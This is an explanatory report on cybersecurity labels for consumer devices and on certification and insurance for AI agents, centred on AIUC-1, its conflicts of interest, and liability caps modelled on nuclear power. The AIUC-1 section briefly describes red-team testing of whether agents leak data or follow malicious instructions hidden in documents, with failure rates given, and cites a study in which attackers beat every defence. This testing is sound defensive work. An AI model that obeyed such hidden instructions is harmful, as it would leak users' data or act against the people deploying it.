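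All nine ASUS routers had Level 2, one level above the legal minimum. ASUS may have wanted to stand out or to prepare for a stricter rule. Singapore plans to raise the minimum for routers to Level 2 by the end of 2027, which will add requirements such as secure storage of sensitive data. The government explained that Level 1 doesn't protect against more sophisticated attacks, and that attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers, as part of a global network that the authorities acted against in 2025. A customer or government that requires a certificate can raise the standard after everyone has joined, but a voluntary label might lose holders by doing so.

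Manufacturers also have some reasons to apply for a label when their products don't require one. Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* reports that Singapore has agreements with Japan, Finland, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which reduce the cost of qualifying in more than one country. Singapore's labelling scheme has received applications for over 1,000 products. In an interview with Cybersecurity Magazine, the Singapore agency named the number of labelled products as one of its measures of impact. This number measures uptake, so a rule that forces manufacturers to apply will raise it even if no shopper looks at the label.

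### An American mark without products

No product in American shops carries the US Cyber Trust Mark, more than three years after the Biden administration announced it. The mark is a voluntary label for household devices such as video doorbells and baby monitors. Under the plan, independent laboratories will test each device together with its app and cloud service. Shoppers will be able to scan a code on the box for details such as how long the manufacturer promises to provide security updates.

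The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the Cyber Trust Mark scheme in March 2024. It chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, to lead the private bodies that would award the label. In June 2025 the FCC paused the scheme because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China. UL stepped down on 19 December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026).

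Some doubted that the pause was necessary. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, argued that the FCC could require UL to test devices only outside China, as Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, also thought the FCC could manage the risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*. The chairman, Brendan Carr, wanted an administrator with no worrying links to China.

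The scheme restarted slowly. In April 2026 the FCC named a new leader, the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit that certifies connected devices (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). In August it conditionally approved two more bodies to award the label, but none of the conditionally approved bodies could yet accept applications from manufacturers (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditonally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026). Each must first sign a trademark agreement and obtain accreditation for standards that the FCC hasn't finished writing.

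In late October the FCC asked for comments, due by 23 December 2026, on the label's design, the complaints process and how often manufacturers should renew. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that an advisory committee had proposed every five years, but the FCC's staff preferred every three. The FCC expects the first labelled products in late 2027, according to *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026).

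Funding is another obstacle because the government will not pay for the scheme. The bodies that award the label must share its running costs and start work before they can earn fees. They also have an incentive to wait, since investing heavily makes little sense until they know that manufacturers will apply.

Manufacturers also have reason to be cautious, because the FCC refused to protect holders of the mark from lawsuits, as the law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). If someone hacks a labelled camera, its owner may argue in court that the label was misleading. Grace Burkard of ioXt told Collins that Americans are willing to pay more for better-protected devices, but so far the only evidence is what people say in surveys.

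*Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of June 2025, told officials to begin changing federal purchasing rules to require vendors of consumer devices "to carry United States Cyber Trust Mark labeling for those products" by 4 January 2027. On the FCC's forecast, the first labelled product will arrive many months after that date, so agencies that enforced the deadline would have no eligible devices to buy.

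Federal agencies may also be poorly prepared to enforce such a rule. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that only seven of 22 agencies had fully met a requirement to keep an inventory of their connected devices. An agency that doesn't know which devices it owns will find it hard to ensure that they all have a label.

Demand for the voluntary Cyber Trust Mark is still untested, because no manufacturer has been able to apply for it. The delay was probably easier because the mark is voluntary, so no manufacturer lost a sale when the FCC paused it. Singapore requires its label on routers, so if it suspended the label, it would have to stop the sale of new models or abandon the rule.

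### What a requirement does to audits

When a customer insists on a certificate, some suppliers will want it without doing the work behind it. Olivier Boiral, who studies management standards, compared ISO certificates to university degrees in a 2012 paper and described companies that treated the audit like an exam. Their employees crammed beforehand and forgot much of what they had learned afterwards. Ardent could write a policy on fair ranking the week before an audit and not look at it again until the next audit.

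A supplier can also keep the audit narrow. In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes the system to be examined and designs its own controls, and only the security criteria are compulsory, so it can leave out privacy, for example. A narrow scope can also be sensible. Under PCI DSS, a shop can reduce the part of its network that needs assessment by not storing card numbers, which makes customers safer. But a purchasing department that asks only a yes-or-no question can't tell a sensible scope from an evasive one. Zorz (2026) similarly notes in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that an evaluation of a security product covers one version in one configuration.

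Gatekeepers can unintentionally encourage cheap auditing. If a customer accepts every SOC 2 report equally, a supplier gains nothing from hiring a thorough accountant. The card networks partly addressed this problem by having their council approve PCI assessors, review samples of their reports and remove assessors whose work is poor. Merchants still choose and pay their assessors, so assessors still have a reason to be lenient, but they risk losing their approval if they are.

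An audit costs small suppliers more relative to their sales, so a customer that demands a SOC 2 report may lose good small suppliers and get fewer bids and higher prices. Some gatekeepers reduce the burden by asking less of smaller or less risky suppliers, as the card networks do with their self-assessment questionnaires. This keeps more suppliers in the market, but the gatekeeper has to trust many of them to check themselves.

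### Whether certified firms do better

Well-run companies are more likely to apply for a certificate, so holders would probably have fewer problems than other companies even if certification achieved nothing. This weakens the British government's main statistic on Cyber Essentials. In a parliamentary answer, the minister Kanishka Narayan cited insurance data showing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

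A gap that large is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the certificate's effect, because a manager who installs updates promptly will have fewer incidents with or without a certificate and is also more likely to pass. Narayan said the government has no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year. But it knows which organisations are certified, so it could match that list with breach reports.

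Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University examined 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet in small companies' networks, and found that the five Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them. This is a good reason to adopt the controls, but it doesn't show that certified companies keep them in place all year.

Researchers know more about ISO 14001, the management-system standard for environmental performance, because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions whether or not they are certified. Michael Toffel compared thousands of factories in a 2006 working paper and found that those that sought certification already had better environmental records. When he matched them with similar uncertified factories, the certified ones later improved more. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reached a similar conclusion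 in 2005, also after adjusting for the kinds of factory that apply.

Matching can only account for differences that researchers can see. Suppose a factory hires a director who cares about pollution, and the director repairs the leaks and applies for ISO 14001 in the same year. The certificate will appear to have caused an improvement that the director would have made anyway. These studies therefore make it plausible that certification helps, but they don't prove it.

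Evidence on security certificates is less useful to customers because several studies of ISO/IEC 27001 have looked at profits instead of breaches. In 2016, Carol Hsu and colleagues found no significant effect on company performance, but in 2022 Matteo Podrecca and colleagues found gains in sales and profitability. A certificate could raise profits by winning contracts without changing security. SOC 2 is even harder to study because researchers can't get a full list of the companies that have a report.

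How seriously a company takes the standard seems to matter more than whether it has the certificate. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in 2011 that factories that fully implemented ISO 14001 performed better than uncertified ones, but certified factories that implemented it poorly did not. In an earlier survey of certified companies in China, Christmann and Glen Taylor found that companies followed the standard more closely if their customers monitored them and were likely to punish failures. A gatekeeper that occasionally visits a supplier or reads the full report may therefore get much more from the same certificate than one that only files it.

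Compulsory certification also gives researchers a better way to measure the effect. The Ministry of Defence's deadline will push suppliers that would never have chosen certification to get it. If their incidents fall in 2027 compared with those of similar companies outside the defence industry, the explanation is much less likely to be that more careful managers chose to certify.

### AI certificates in tenders

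Microsoft is the best-known corporate buyer to name an AI certificate. It requires suppliers that handle its data to follow a security and privacy programme, and since late 2024 it has included ISO/IEC 42001 certification among the evidence it requests from suppliers of some AI systems. Microsoft also holds the certificate, so this is an early case of a certified company passing the requirement on to its suppliers. Because so few organisations hold the certificate, a single buyer of Microsoft's size could make a large difference to demand.

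Public buyers have more often asked AI suppliers for information, contract terms or a security approval. British government guidance from 2024 gives departments questions to ask bidders about their use of AI. The European Commission has supported model contract clauses that require a supplier of high-risk AI to manage the system's risks and document it. In the United States, a cloud-based AI service generally needs approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, before federal agencies can use it. FedRAMP covers the security of the service but not, for example, whether an AI model ranks jobseekers fairly.

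Under the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, a public buyer may require a label only if the label's criteria relate to what it is buying, and it must accept equivalent labels. It may also ask for proof that a supplier's quality management meets a standard, but it must accept equivalents there too. These rules prevent a city from favouring one certifier's customers. They also reduce the need for any particular AI certificate, because a bidder can offer a different one or try to show that its own evidence is just as good.

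The wording of a tender determines how much a certificate is worth to a supplier. If the certificate is a condition of bidding, a supplier without one loses the whole contract. If it is "desirable" but earns no points, it may be worth nothing. If it earns points, its value may still be small. Suppose a buyer awards 2 points out of 100 for an AI certificate and 40 for price, with the lowest bid getting all 40 and higher bids getting proportionally fewer. A supplier without the certificate can make up the difference by bidding about 5% less, so on a £1 million contract the certificate is worth roughly £50,000.

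The buyer needs to specify the certificate's scope just as carefully. Ardent could use its support chatbot's certificate to satisfy a clause that asks bidders to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but not one that requires the certificate's scope to include the recruitment software on offer. The buyer could also ask for the Statement of Applicability and the results of age-bias tests to learn more about how Ardent's software treats applicants.

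A public employer has an unusually good reason to write such a clause. British public bodies must by law consider how their decisions affect equality, including between people of different ages. A council that buys ranking software therefore has to take some account of the people the software rejects, which a private employer may have little commercial reason to do. If several large councils asked for the same evidence, vendors would have to produce it and could then show it to every other employer at almost no extra cost.

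## Insurers as a source of demand

Insurers, like large customers, can require a certificate, and they have a stronger reason to care whether it is accurate. Most of the harm from unfair hiring software falls on rejected applicants rather than the employer that bought it, but an insurer that covers an AI agent has to pay the claims if the agent gives a thousand people wrong tax advice. An insurer could become the relying party that most AI labels lack, because it loses money if the auditor was careless and has the staff to notice.

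### Why accuracy is worth money to an insurer

Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of careful and careless AI vendors but can't tell them apart. Each year a careful vendor has a 1% chance of a $2 million loss and a careless one has a 3% chance. Claims average $40,000 a year per vendor, and the insurer charges everyone $60,000 to cover its expenses and leave a profit. A rival then finds a reliable test and offers careful vendors the same cover for $30,000. They leave, and the first insurer keeps only the careless vendors, whose claims average $60,000 and use up the whole premium. This is Akerlof's lemons problem with the insurer as the badly informed party, and it gives insurers a reason to pay for a good test.

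An insurer gains from knowing the risk but doesn't necessarily want it to be low. If every vendor halved its risk, competition would push premiums down, and an insurer that adds a fixed percentage to expected claims would earn less. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), presents this incentive as a strength in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with AIUC's founders. He argues that insurers avoid needlessly heavy requirements because they want their clients to grow and buy more cover, and avoid lax ones because they pay for the failures.

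An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm that its client never has to pay for. Ardent's jobseekers seldom learn why the software rejected them, so few will sue, and an insurer could cover Ardent profitably for years without asking about age bias. Insurers' interest in safety therefore depends on liability law. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that current law is too weak to hold AI companies accountable for catastrophic risks.

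### Boilers, wiring and the law

Boiler explosions were common in nineteenth-century America. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The next year Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors regularly checked insured factories' boilers for corrosion and cracks, and the company could cancel the policy if the owner ignored a defect. The inspector worked for the firm that would pay for the damage from an explosion, so an owner who wanted a more lenient inspector had to find another insurer.

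Underwriters Laboratories (UL) did something similar for electrical products. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair, and in 1894 he persuaded fire insurers to fund a testing laboratory. Joint funding mattered because a single insurer paying for the tests would have helped its rivals as much as itself. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, so UL also adopted the applicant-pays model.

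The law was responsible for much of UL's effect on electrical safety, which AIUC's founders cite as proof that insurers' incentives can make a technology safer. Insurers and engineers agreed on a national wiring code in 1897, and cities and states gradually adopted it. Local inspectors then looked for products that a recognised laboratory had tested, so a builder who installed an untested switch could fail the inspection even if the building was uninsured. Massachusetts likewise introduced compulsory rules for boiler construction in 1907, two years after an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, and most states eventually adopted a model code from the mechanical engineers' association. Many states also accept an insurer's boiler inspection in place of a government one, which gives owners another reason to buy the insurance.

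Where the law did not impose an insurer's rules, customers could avoid them by choosing another insurer. The Philadelphia Contributionship, founded in 1752, sent surveyors to examine houses before it insured them against fire. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front. Within three years, a rival opened that insured those houses for an extra charge.

Dattani also credits insurers' crash tests with leading to airbags. American insurers did test cars, but they also went to court. State Farm challenged the government's decision to abandon a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. Insurers with a lot to lose from accidents may do more good by lobbying for a compulsory rule than by offering discounts.

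### What a certificate can save on premiums

A certificate can reduce a vendor's premium by at most

*fall in expected loss × insurer's mark-up.*

The expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. The mark-up covers the insurer's expenses, its profit and some reward for uncertainty. With a 2% yearly chance of a $2 million loss, the expected loss is $40,000, and multiplying it by a mark-up of 1.5 gives a premium of $60,000. If certification halves the risk, or convinces the insurer that the risk was only half as large to begin with, the vendor saves $30,000 a year.

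If certification costs $60,000 a year, the discount covers half of it. Even if certification removed the risk entirely, the vendor would save no more than the $60,000 premium. A discount alone can justify certification only if the vendor's losses are larger.

| Yearly risk | Premium | Saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing $50,000 | $7,500 | $3,750 |
| 2% chance of losing $2 million | $60,000 | $30,000 |
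| 2% chance of losing $4 million | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 2% chance of losing $20 million | $600,000 | $300,000 |

Most known AI losses belong in the upper half of the table. Dattani, citing a study by the accounting firm EY, said that large companies were losing about a million dollars at a time and smaller ones thousands or tens of thousands. In one of the best-known incidents, Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's refund policy, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

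A customer's insurance requirement can make certification worth buying, even if the customer never asks for certification. Suppose a bank will buy Ardent's software only if Ardent has $2 million of AI cover, and the only insurer willing to sell that cover requires certification. If the contract earns Ardent $200,000, it is worth Ardent spending $60,000 on certification and $30,000 on the policy.

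AIUC seems to expect to sell its certificate this way. Nathan Labenz, who conducted the interview and has invested in AIUC, had asked the developer of an AI agent called Tasklet whether he would like insurance. The developer said the agent had a very good record so far, but he wanted the cover anyway, if only to show it to prospective corporate customers.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to tie an AI certificate to insurance. It has 51 requirements, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). They fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's advertisement, counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls within these requirements. A vendor might have to filter out answers that its source documents don't support, or write a plan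 for handling a serious failure. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that outsiders test an agent's tool calls (the actions it takes in other software) every three months.

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the standard concerns disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer will tolerate different risks. That makes the report more useful to a customer who reads all of it than to one who looks only for a badge. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", as *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes, so the vendor decides which of its products count as one.

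AIUC first compares the vendor's existing practices with the standard and quotes a price. Its staff then help the vendor fix the gaps, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and AIUC attacks the finished agent to see whether it leaks data, invents answers or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. Finally, a separate auditor examines the evidence, which includes the agent's code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that does this work. Fin, which makes customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the whole process takes four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the attacks every quarter.

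These attacks test the product itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't do. Kvist said that agents sometimes fail up to 25% of certain attacks in the first round, and that AIUC often sees those failure rates drop by 90% after repairs. That would reduce a 25% rate to 2.5%, but a vendor that knows which attacks it failed can block those and remain open to others. Labenz cited *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter and that deciding when to stop testing is a matter of judgement.

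The help with repairs is more questionable, because AIUC advises the vendor and then tests the result. ISO's rules forbid that combination for certifiers of management systems. The help probably makes customers' agents safer, and the separate auditor provides some protection, but AIUC itself runs the tests, which are the most valuable part of the certificate.

The vendor chooses the auditor, so auditors have the usual reason to be lenient about the paperwork. Until recently, vendors had little choice. In May 2026, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* described Schellman as the only accredited auditor, with the certifier LRQA running a pilot. BSI now offers an audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. More auditors will shorten the queue and increase competition for clients, but they can't pass a vendor that fails AIUC's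 own attacks.

Labenz guessed that a certificate costs five to six figures in dollars, and Kvist called that range broadly correct. The price rises with the size of the product and its risks. The $60,000 in the example is therefore realistic, although it excludes the cost of the vendor's own engineering work.

### Who has bought it

Few companies seem to hold an AIUC-1 certificate so far. ai-era.pages.dev could confirm only three in May 2026. Companies that have announced one include the voice-software maker ElevenLabs, the coding platform Lovable, Fin, KPMG's American firm, and Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to auditors. Others may hold one without having announced it. All five named here sell mainly or partly to businesses, as one would expect if vendors want the certificate for procurement.

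As with ISO/IEC 42001, interest in AIUC's standard is much wider than certification. AIUC's consortium of corporate security leaders has grown from more than 60 members to more than 250, but advising on a standard takes little effort and doesn't commit their employers to asking for the certificate. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) found that start-up founders had mixed reactions when AIUC launched. AIUC's investors are more confident, and the company has now raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

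A partnership announced in October 2026 may increase demand more than the insurance does. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which created SOC 2, has joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that the certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. Corporate customers already ask for SOC 2 reports, so AIUC-1 could reach them as an addition to a familiar document.

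### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 11 February that it had become the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its software answers telephones, books appointments and makes sales calls for other businesses. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial losses from data leaks and from hallucinations, which are false statements that the AI presents as fact. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds that the policy applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. For example, a hotel might have a claim if its voice agent promised guests refunds that they weren't owed.

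AIUC acts as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who bear the risk and pay the claims. The cover comes through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large or unusual risks. Stan's description of AIUC as underwriting the risk is true only in the sense that AIUC assesses vendors and helps set prices.

ElevenLabs does not name the insurer or disclose the policy's limit. A customer needs both facts, along with the exclusions, to know what the insurance is worth. A $1 million limit would be ample for a dentist's appointment line but of little use to a bank whose agent had given thousands of callers wrong advice.

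According to the announcement, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 in each if AIUC spread them evenly. A fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts would have about a two in three chance of never appearing in 417 tests. ElevenLabs has over three million agents in use, so a fault that rare could still affect many callers. Deliberate attacks should expose faults faster than ordinary conversation does, which makes the tests more informative than this calculation suggests, but they are still better at finding common failures than rare, expensive ones.

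ElevenLabs also says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer finished in four weeks. A certified platform can therefore make certification cheaper for the businesses that build on it. But many certified agents then depend on the same software and could fail together.

### When the author of the standard sells the insurance

AIUC arranges insurance for AI agents that it has tested and certified against its own standard. Zack Korman, cited in *What to Make of AIUC-1*, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The usual comparison is with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to bonds that later failed.

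Kvist answered that Moody's lost nothing directly when those bonds failed, whereas AIUC has money at stake. The insurers pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies it arranges, so it earns less after a bad year. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes this as a commission plus a second one that depends on results. If losses were very large, Kvist said, the insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

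How well this works depends on AIUC's share of the insurers' profit or loss. Suppose AIUC charges $60,000 to certify a careless vendor that has a 10% chance of a $2 million loss and pays a $60,000 premium. The insurers can expect to lose $140,000 on the policy. If AIUC's share is 20%, it can expect to lose $28,000, which still leaves it $32,000 of its fee. Its share would have to exceed about 43% before certifying the vendor lost it money. The risk of losing its insurers may therefore do more than the commission to keep AIUC's tests strict, but that risk acts slowly, because it may take several years of claims to show that the tests were too easy.

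AIUC also faces no underwriting losses from a certified vendor that doesn't buy insurance through it. In those cases its position is much like TRUSTe's was, because it stands to earn a fee and has a reputation to protect.

A reasonable argument for keeping the two businesses together is that a firm that sees the claims can learn which failures cost money and change its tests accordingly, whereas an ordinary certifier may never find out what happened after the audit. AIUC could settle much of the argument by publishing how many applicants fail and how the claims of certified vendors compare with those of similar uncertified ones.

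### Exclusions and rival policies

Insurers have to decide whether their existing policies already cover AI losses before they can demand certificates as a condition of AI cover. Many ordinary policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for AI losses that it never included in the price. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that disputes over such policies may already be forming.

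Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those covering directors and professional mistakes. That November the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply its own. In January 2026 new optional wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, allowed them to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the withdrawal is broader and proposes four policy measures to build an American market for AI insurance. Because the exclusions are optional, their existence doesn't show how many companies have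 lost cover.

Demand for AIUC-1 could grow if insurers exclude AI risks from general liability policies. Standard wording for excluding data breaches from these policies came into use in America in 2014, and companies that wanted such cover had to buy a separate cyber policy. Kvist expects AI to follow the same path. Insurers could then set conditions for a separate AI policy, and requiring a certificate would be an obvious choice.

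But other insurers offer AI cover without requiring AIUC-1. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. For example, if a vendor promises that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments and the software falls short, Munich Re covers the compensation. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's in 2025. The policy can pay out when a system's performance drops well below its level at the initial assessment, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%.

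Munich Re and Armilla assess the AI system themselves before they offer cover. They have a financial reason to be accurate, but each assessment is a private judgement about one vendor, and other customers may never see it. Insurance can therefore increase demand for testing without creating demand for a public certificate.

More general insurers are joining them. CFC, a London specialist, added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, as part of a series of changes announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). If insurers add AI cover to policies that companies already buy, fewer vendors will need a specialised policy or the certificate that goes with it.

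### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of the theory, because insurers have sold it for more than twenty years and people expected it to make companies more secure. In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined more than 200 documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, and many set prices mainly by the client's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for the client's security, which they usually judged from a questionnaire. A company that spent heavily on security might therefore save very little on its premium.

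Later reviews were also discouraging. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore concluded in 2020 that market forces limited what insurers could do for security. In 2021 researchers for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, found that insurance had so far done little to improve companies' practices.

Price competition was one cause. While claims were low, insurers wanted to sell more policies, and an insurer that insisted on a week-long inspection would have lost clients to a competitor that asked for a short form. This resembles the Philadelphia tree problem, except that the new insurers didn't always charge extra for the risk.

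Insurers also lacked good data on losses. Attackers change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future losses. Fear of lawsuits made this worse. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Woods found in 2023 that lawyers often take charge after a breach and discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case it is used in court. The insurer may then pay the claim without learning which protection failed.

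Insurers became much stricter once they were losing money. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, pushed claims on separate American cyber policies to about 73% of premiums in 2020. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance cost 130% more at the end of 2021 than a year earlier. Many insurers began refusing to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The requirement was easy to state and understand, and it applied to companies that no regulator covered. Prices began to fall in 2023 as competition returned.

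Even then, insurers relied heavily on what clients told them. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. Checking a client's answers after an attack is much cheaper for an insurer than auditing every client, but it comes too late to prevent the attack and leaves the client uninsured.

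AI insurers have even less loss data to work with, and AIUC proposes using test results instead. Insurers know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can estimate a premium if tests show how often and how badly an agent fails. Dattani also suggests agreeing in advance on a fixed payment for a clearly defined failure, which would avoid long disputes. However, the tests don't measure how many people will attack an agent or what they can reach, so an insurer's losses from an agent that fails in 2.5% of attacks could be zero or very large.

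If AI insurance develops as cyber insurance did, most insurers will probably begin with questionnaires and ask for expensive certificates only after heavy losses. A large buyer that wants tested AI agents sooner would do better to ask for the tests directly.

### Losses that strike every policy at once

An insurer can cope with many separate losses far more easily than with a single event that hits all its clients at once. Suppose 10,000 AI vendors each pay $60,000 a year to insure against a 2% yearly chance of losing $2 million. The insurer collects $600 million a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 200 claims a year, totaling $400 million, and in most years the total will be within $60 million of that.

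Now suppose that all the vendors use the same language model, and the 2% is the chance of a fault in the model that harms every one of them. The average yearly cost is still $400 million, but in 49 years out of 50 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes $20 billion. Selling more policies, which made the insurer safer in the first case, now increases its risk of a very large loss. Certifying each vendor separately may not help, since a test that misses the fault in one agent will probably miss it in the rest.

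Ordinary software has already spread losses to many companies at once. In 2017 malicious code called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a failure by AI agents that caused 10,000 losses at once.

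Catastrophic AI risk is also hard to price because, as Kvist acknowledges, there is no loss history. An insurer that charges 1.5 times the expected loss would set a premium of $1.5 million if the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster were one in 10,000, but $150 million if it were one in 100. Without past disasters to go on, the insurer cannot tell which probability is closer.

The damage could also exceed anything the responsible company owns. If a company with $50 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for only a twentieth of it, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the rest. In the extreme case, Levine (2025) notes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. The available insurance would add almost nothing toward a $1 trillion loss, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts AI cover at between $9 million and $50 million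 a policy.

### Compulsory cover with a state backstop

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover a disaster as large as people feared. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and limited the industry's liability. Each operator of a large reactor now buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute afterwards, up to about $160 million for each reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The operator's cover pays claims even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims avoid a long dispute over who was at fault.

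Kvist proposes borrowing from this model for AI, with private insurers covering a broad range of losses and the government acting as a backstop above a cap. He says the government pays for nuclear damage beyond the cap, but the Act leaves Congress to decide after an accident whether to pay. Victims of the worst disasters therefore have a political promise of payment but no guarantee.

Compulsory insurance would solve some problems that have held back voluntary certificates. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, couldn't avoid scrutiny by going uninsured. At least one outside insurer would have to risk money on its judgement of each developer's safety, and the government could compare that judgement with its own. A developer that thought its premium was too high would have a strong reason to produce better evidence of its safety.

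Making developers pay for one another's accidents could strengthen these incentives. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Kvist and Cristian Trout, proposes a mutual insurer, which its members would own jointly. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Nuclear operators have had a peer-review body since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and their mutual insurer takes account of that body's evaluations. But most power companies don't compete closely with one another, whereas leading AI developers guard their methods from rivals. There are also far fewer leading developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more to build a fund of the same size.

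The main objection to a liability cap is that it subsidizes risk-taking. A developer whose liability stops at $16 billion has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Estimates of the subsidy that nuclear reactors receive from their cap vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor, while in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The cap can also be far too low. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, nearly twelve times the American fund. Economists haven't agreed on the value of a cap even for reactors, whose engineering is fairly well understood, so they are unlikely to agree on one for AI.

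A private insurer would also have no financial interest in losses above its policy limit. An insurer with $500 million at risk loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $1 trillion, so it will concentrate on whichever is more likely. This matters more if the worst disasters have causes that smaller accidents don't reveal than if the same precautions prevent both. Good security, for example, protects against both a small theft of data and the theft of a dangerous model.

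Compulsory cover would also amount to a ban on any new model that no insurer would insure at any price. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous systems, but insurers might also refuse a small developer because it was too much trouble to assess. A mandate limited to high-risk uses would exempt many small developers. Dattani thinks nearly every valuable AI product needs an independent test, but that insurance matters most where a system is risky or could harm outsiders, and that a tool for writing advertisements may not need it.

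Some AI agents would escape a mandate because nobody can identify or reach the person who deployed them. For these agents, Eric Alston suggests penalties backed by a bond, in a paper summarised by Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). The money would be set aside before any harm occurred, and an automated system could collect it without finding a defendant. A bond also makes it possible to collect from a company too poor to pay damages, but only up to the amount the company has put down.

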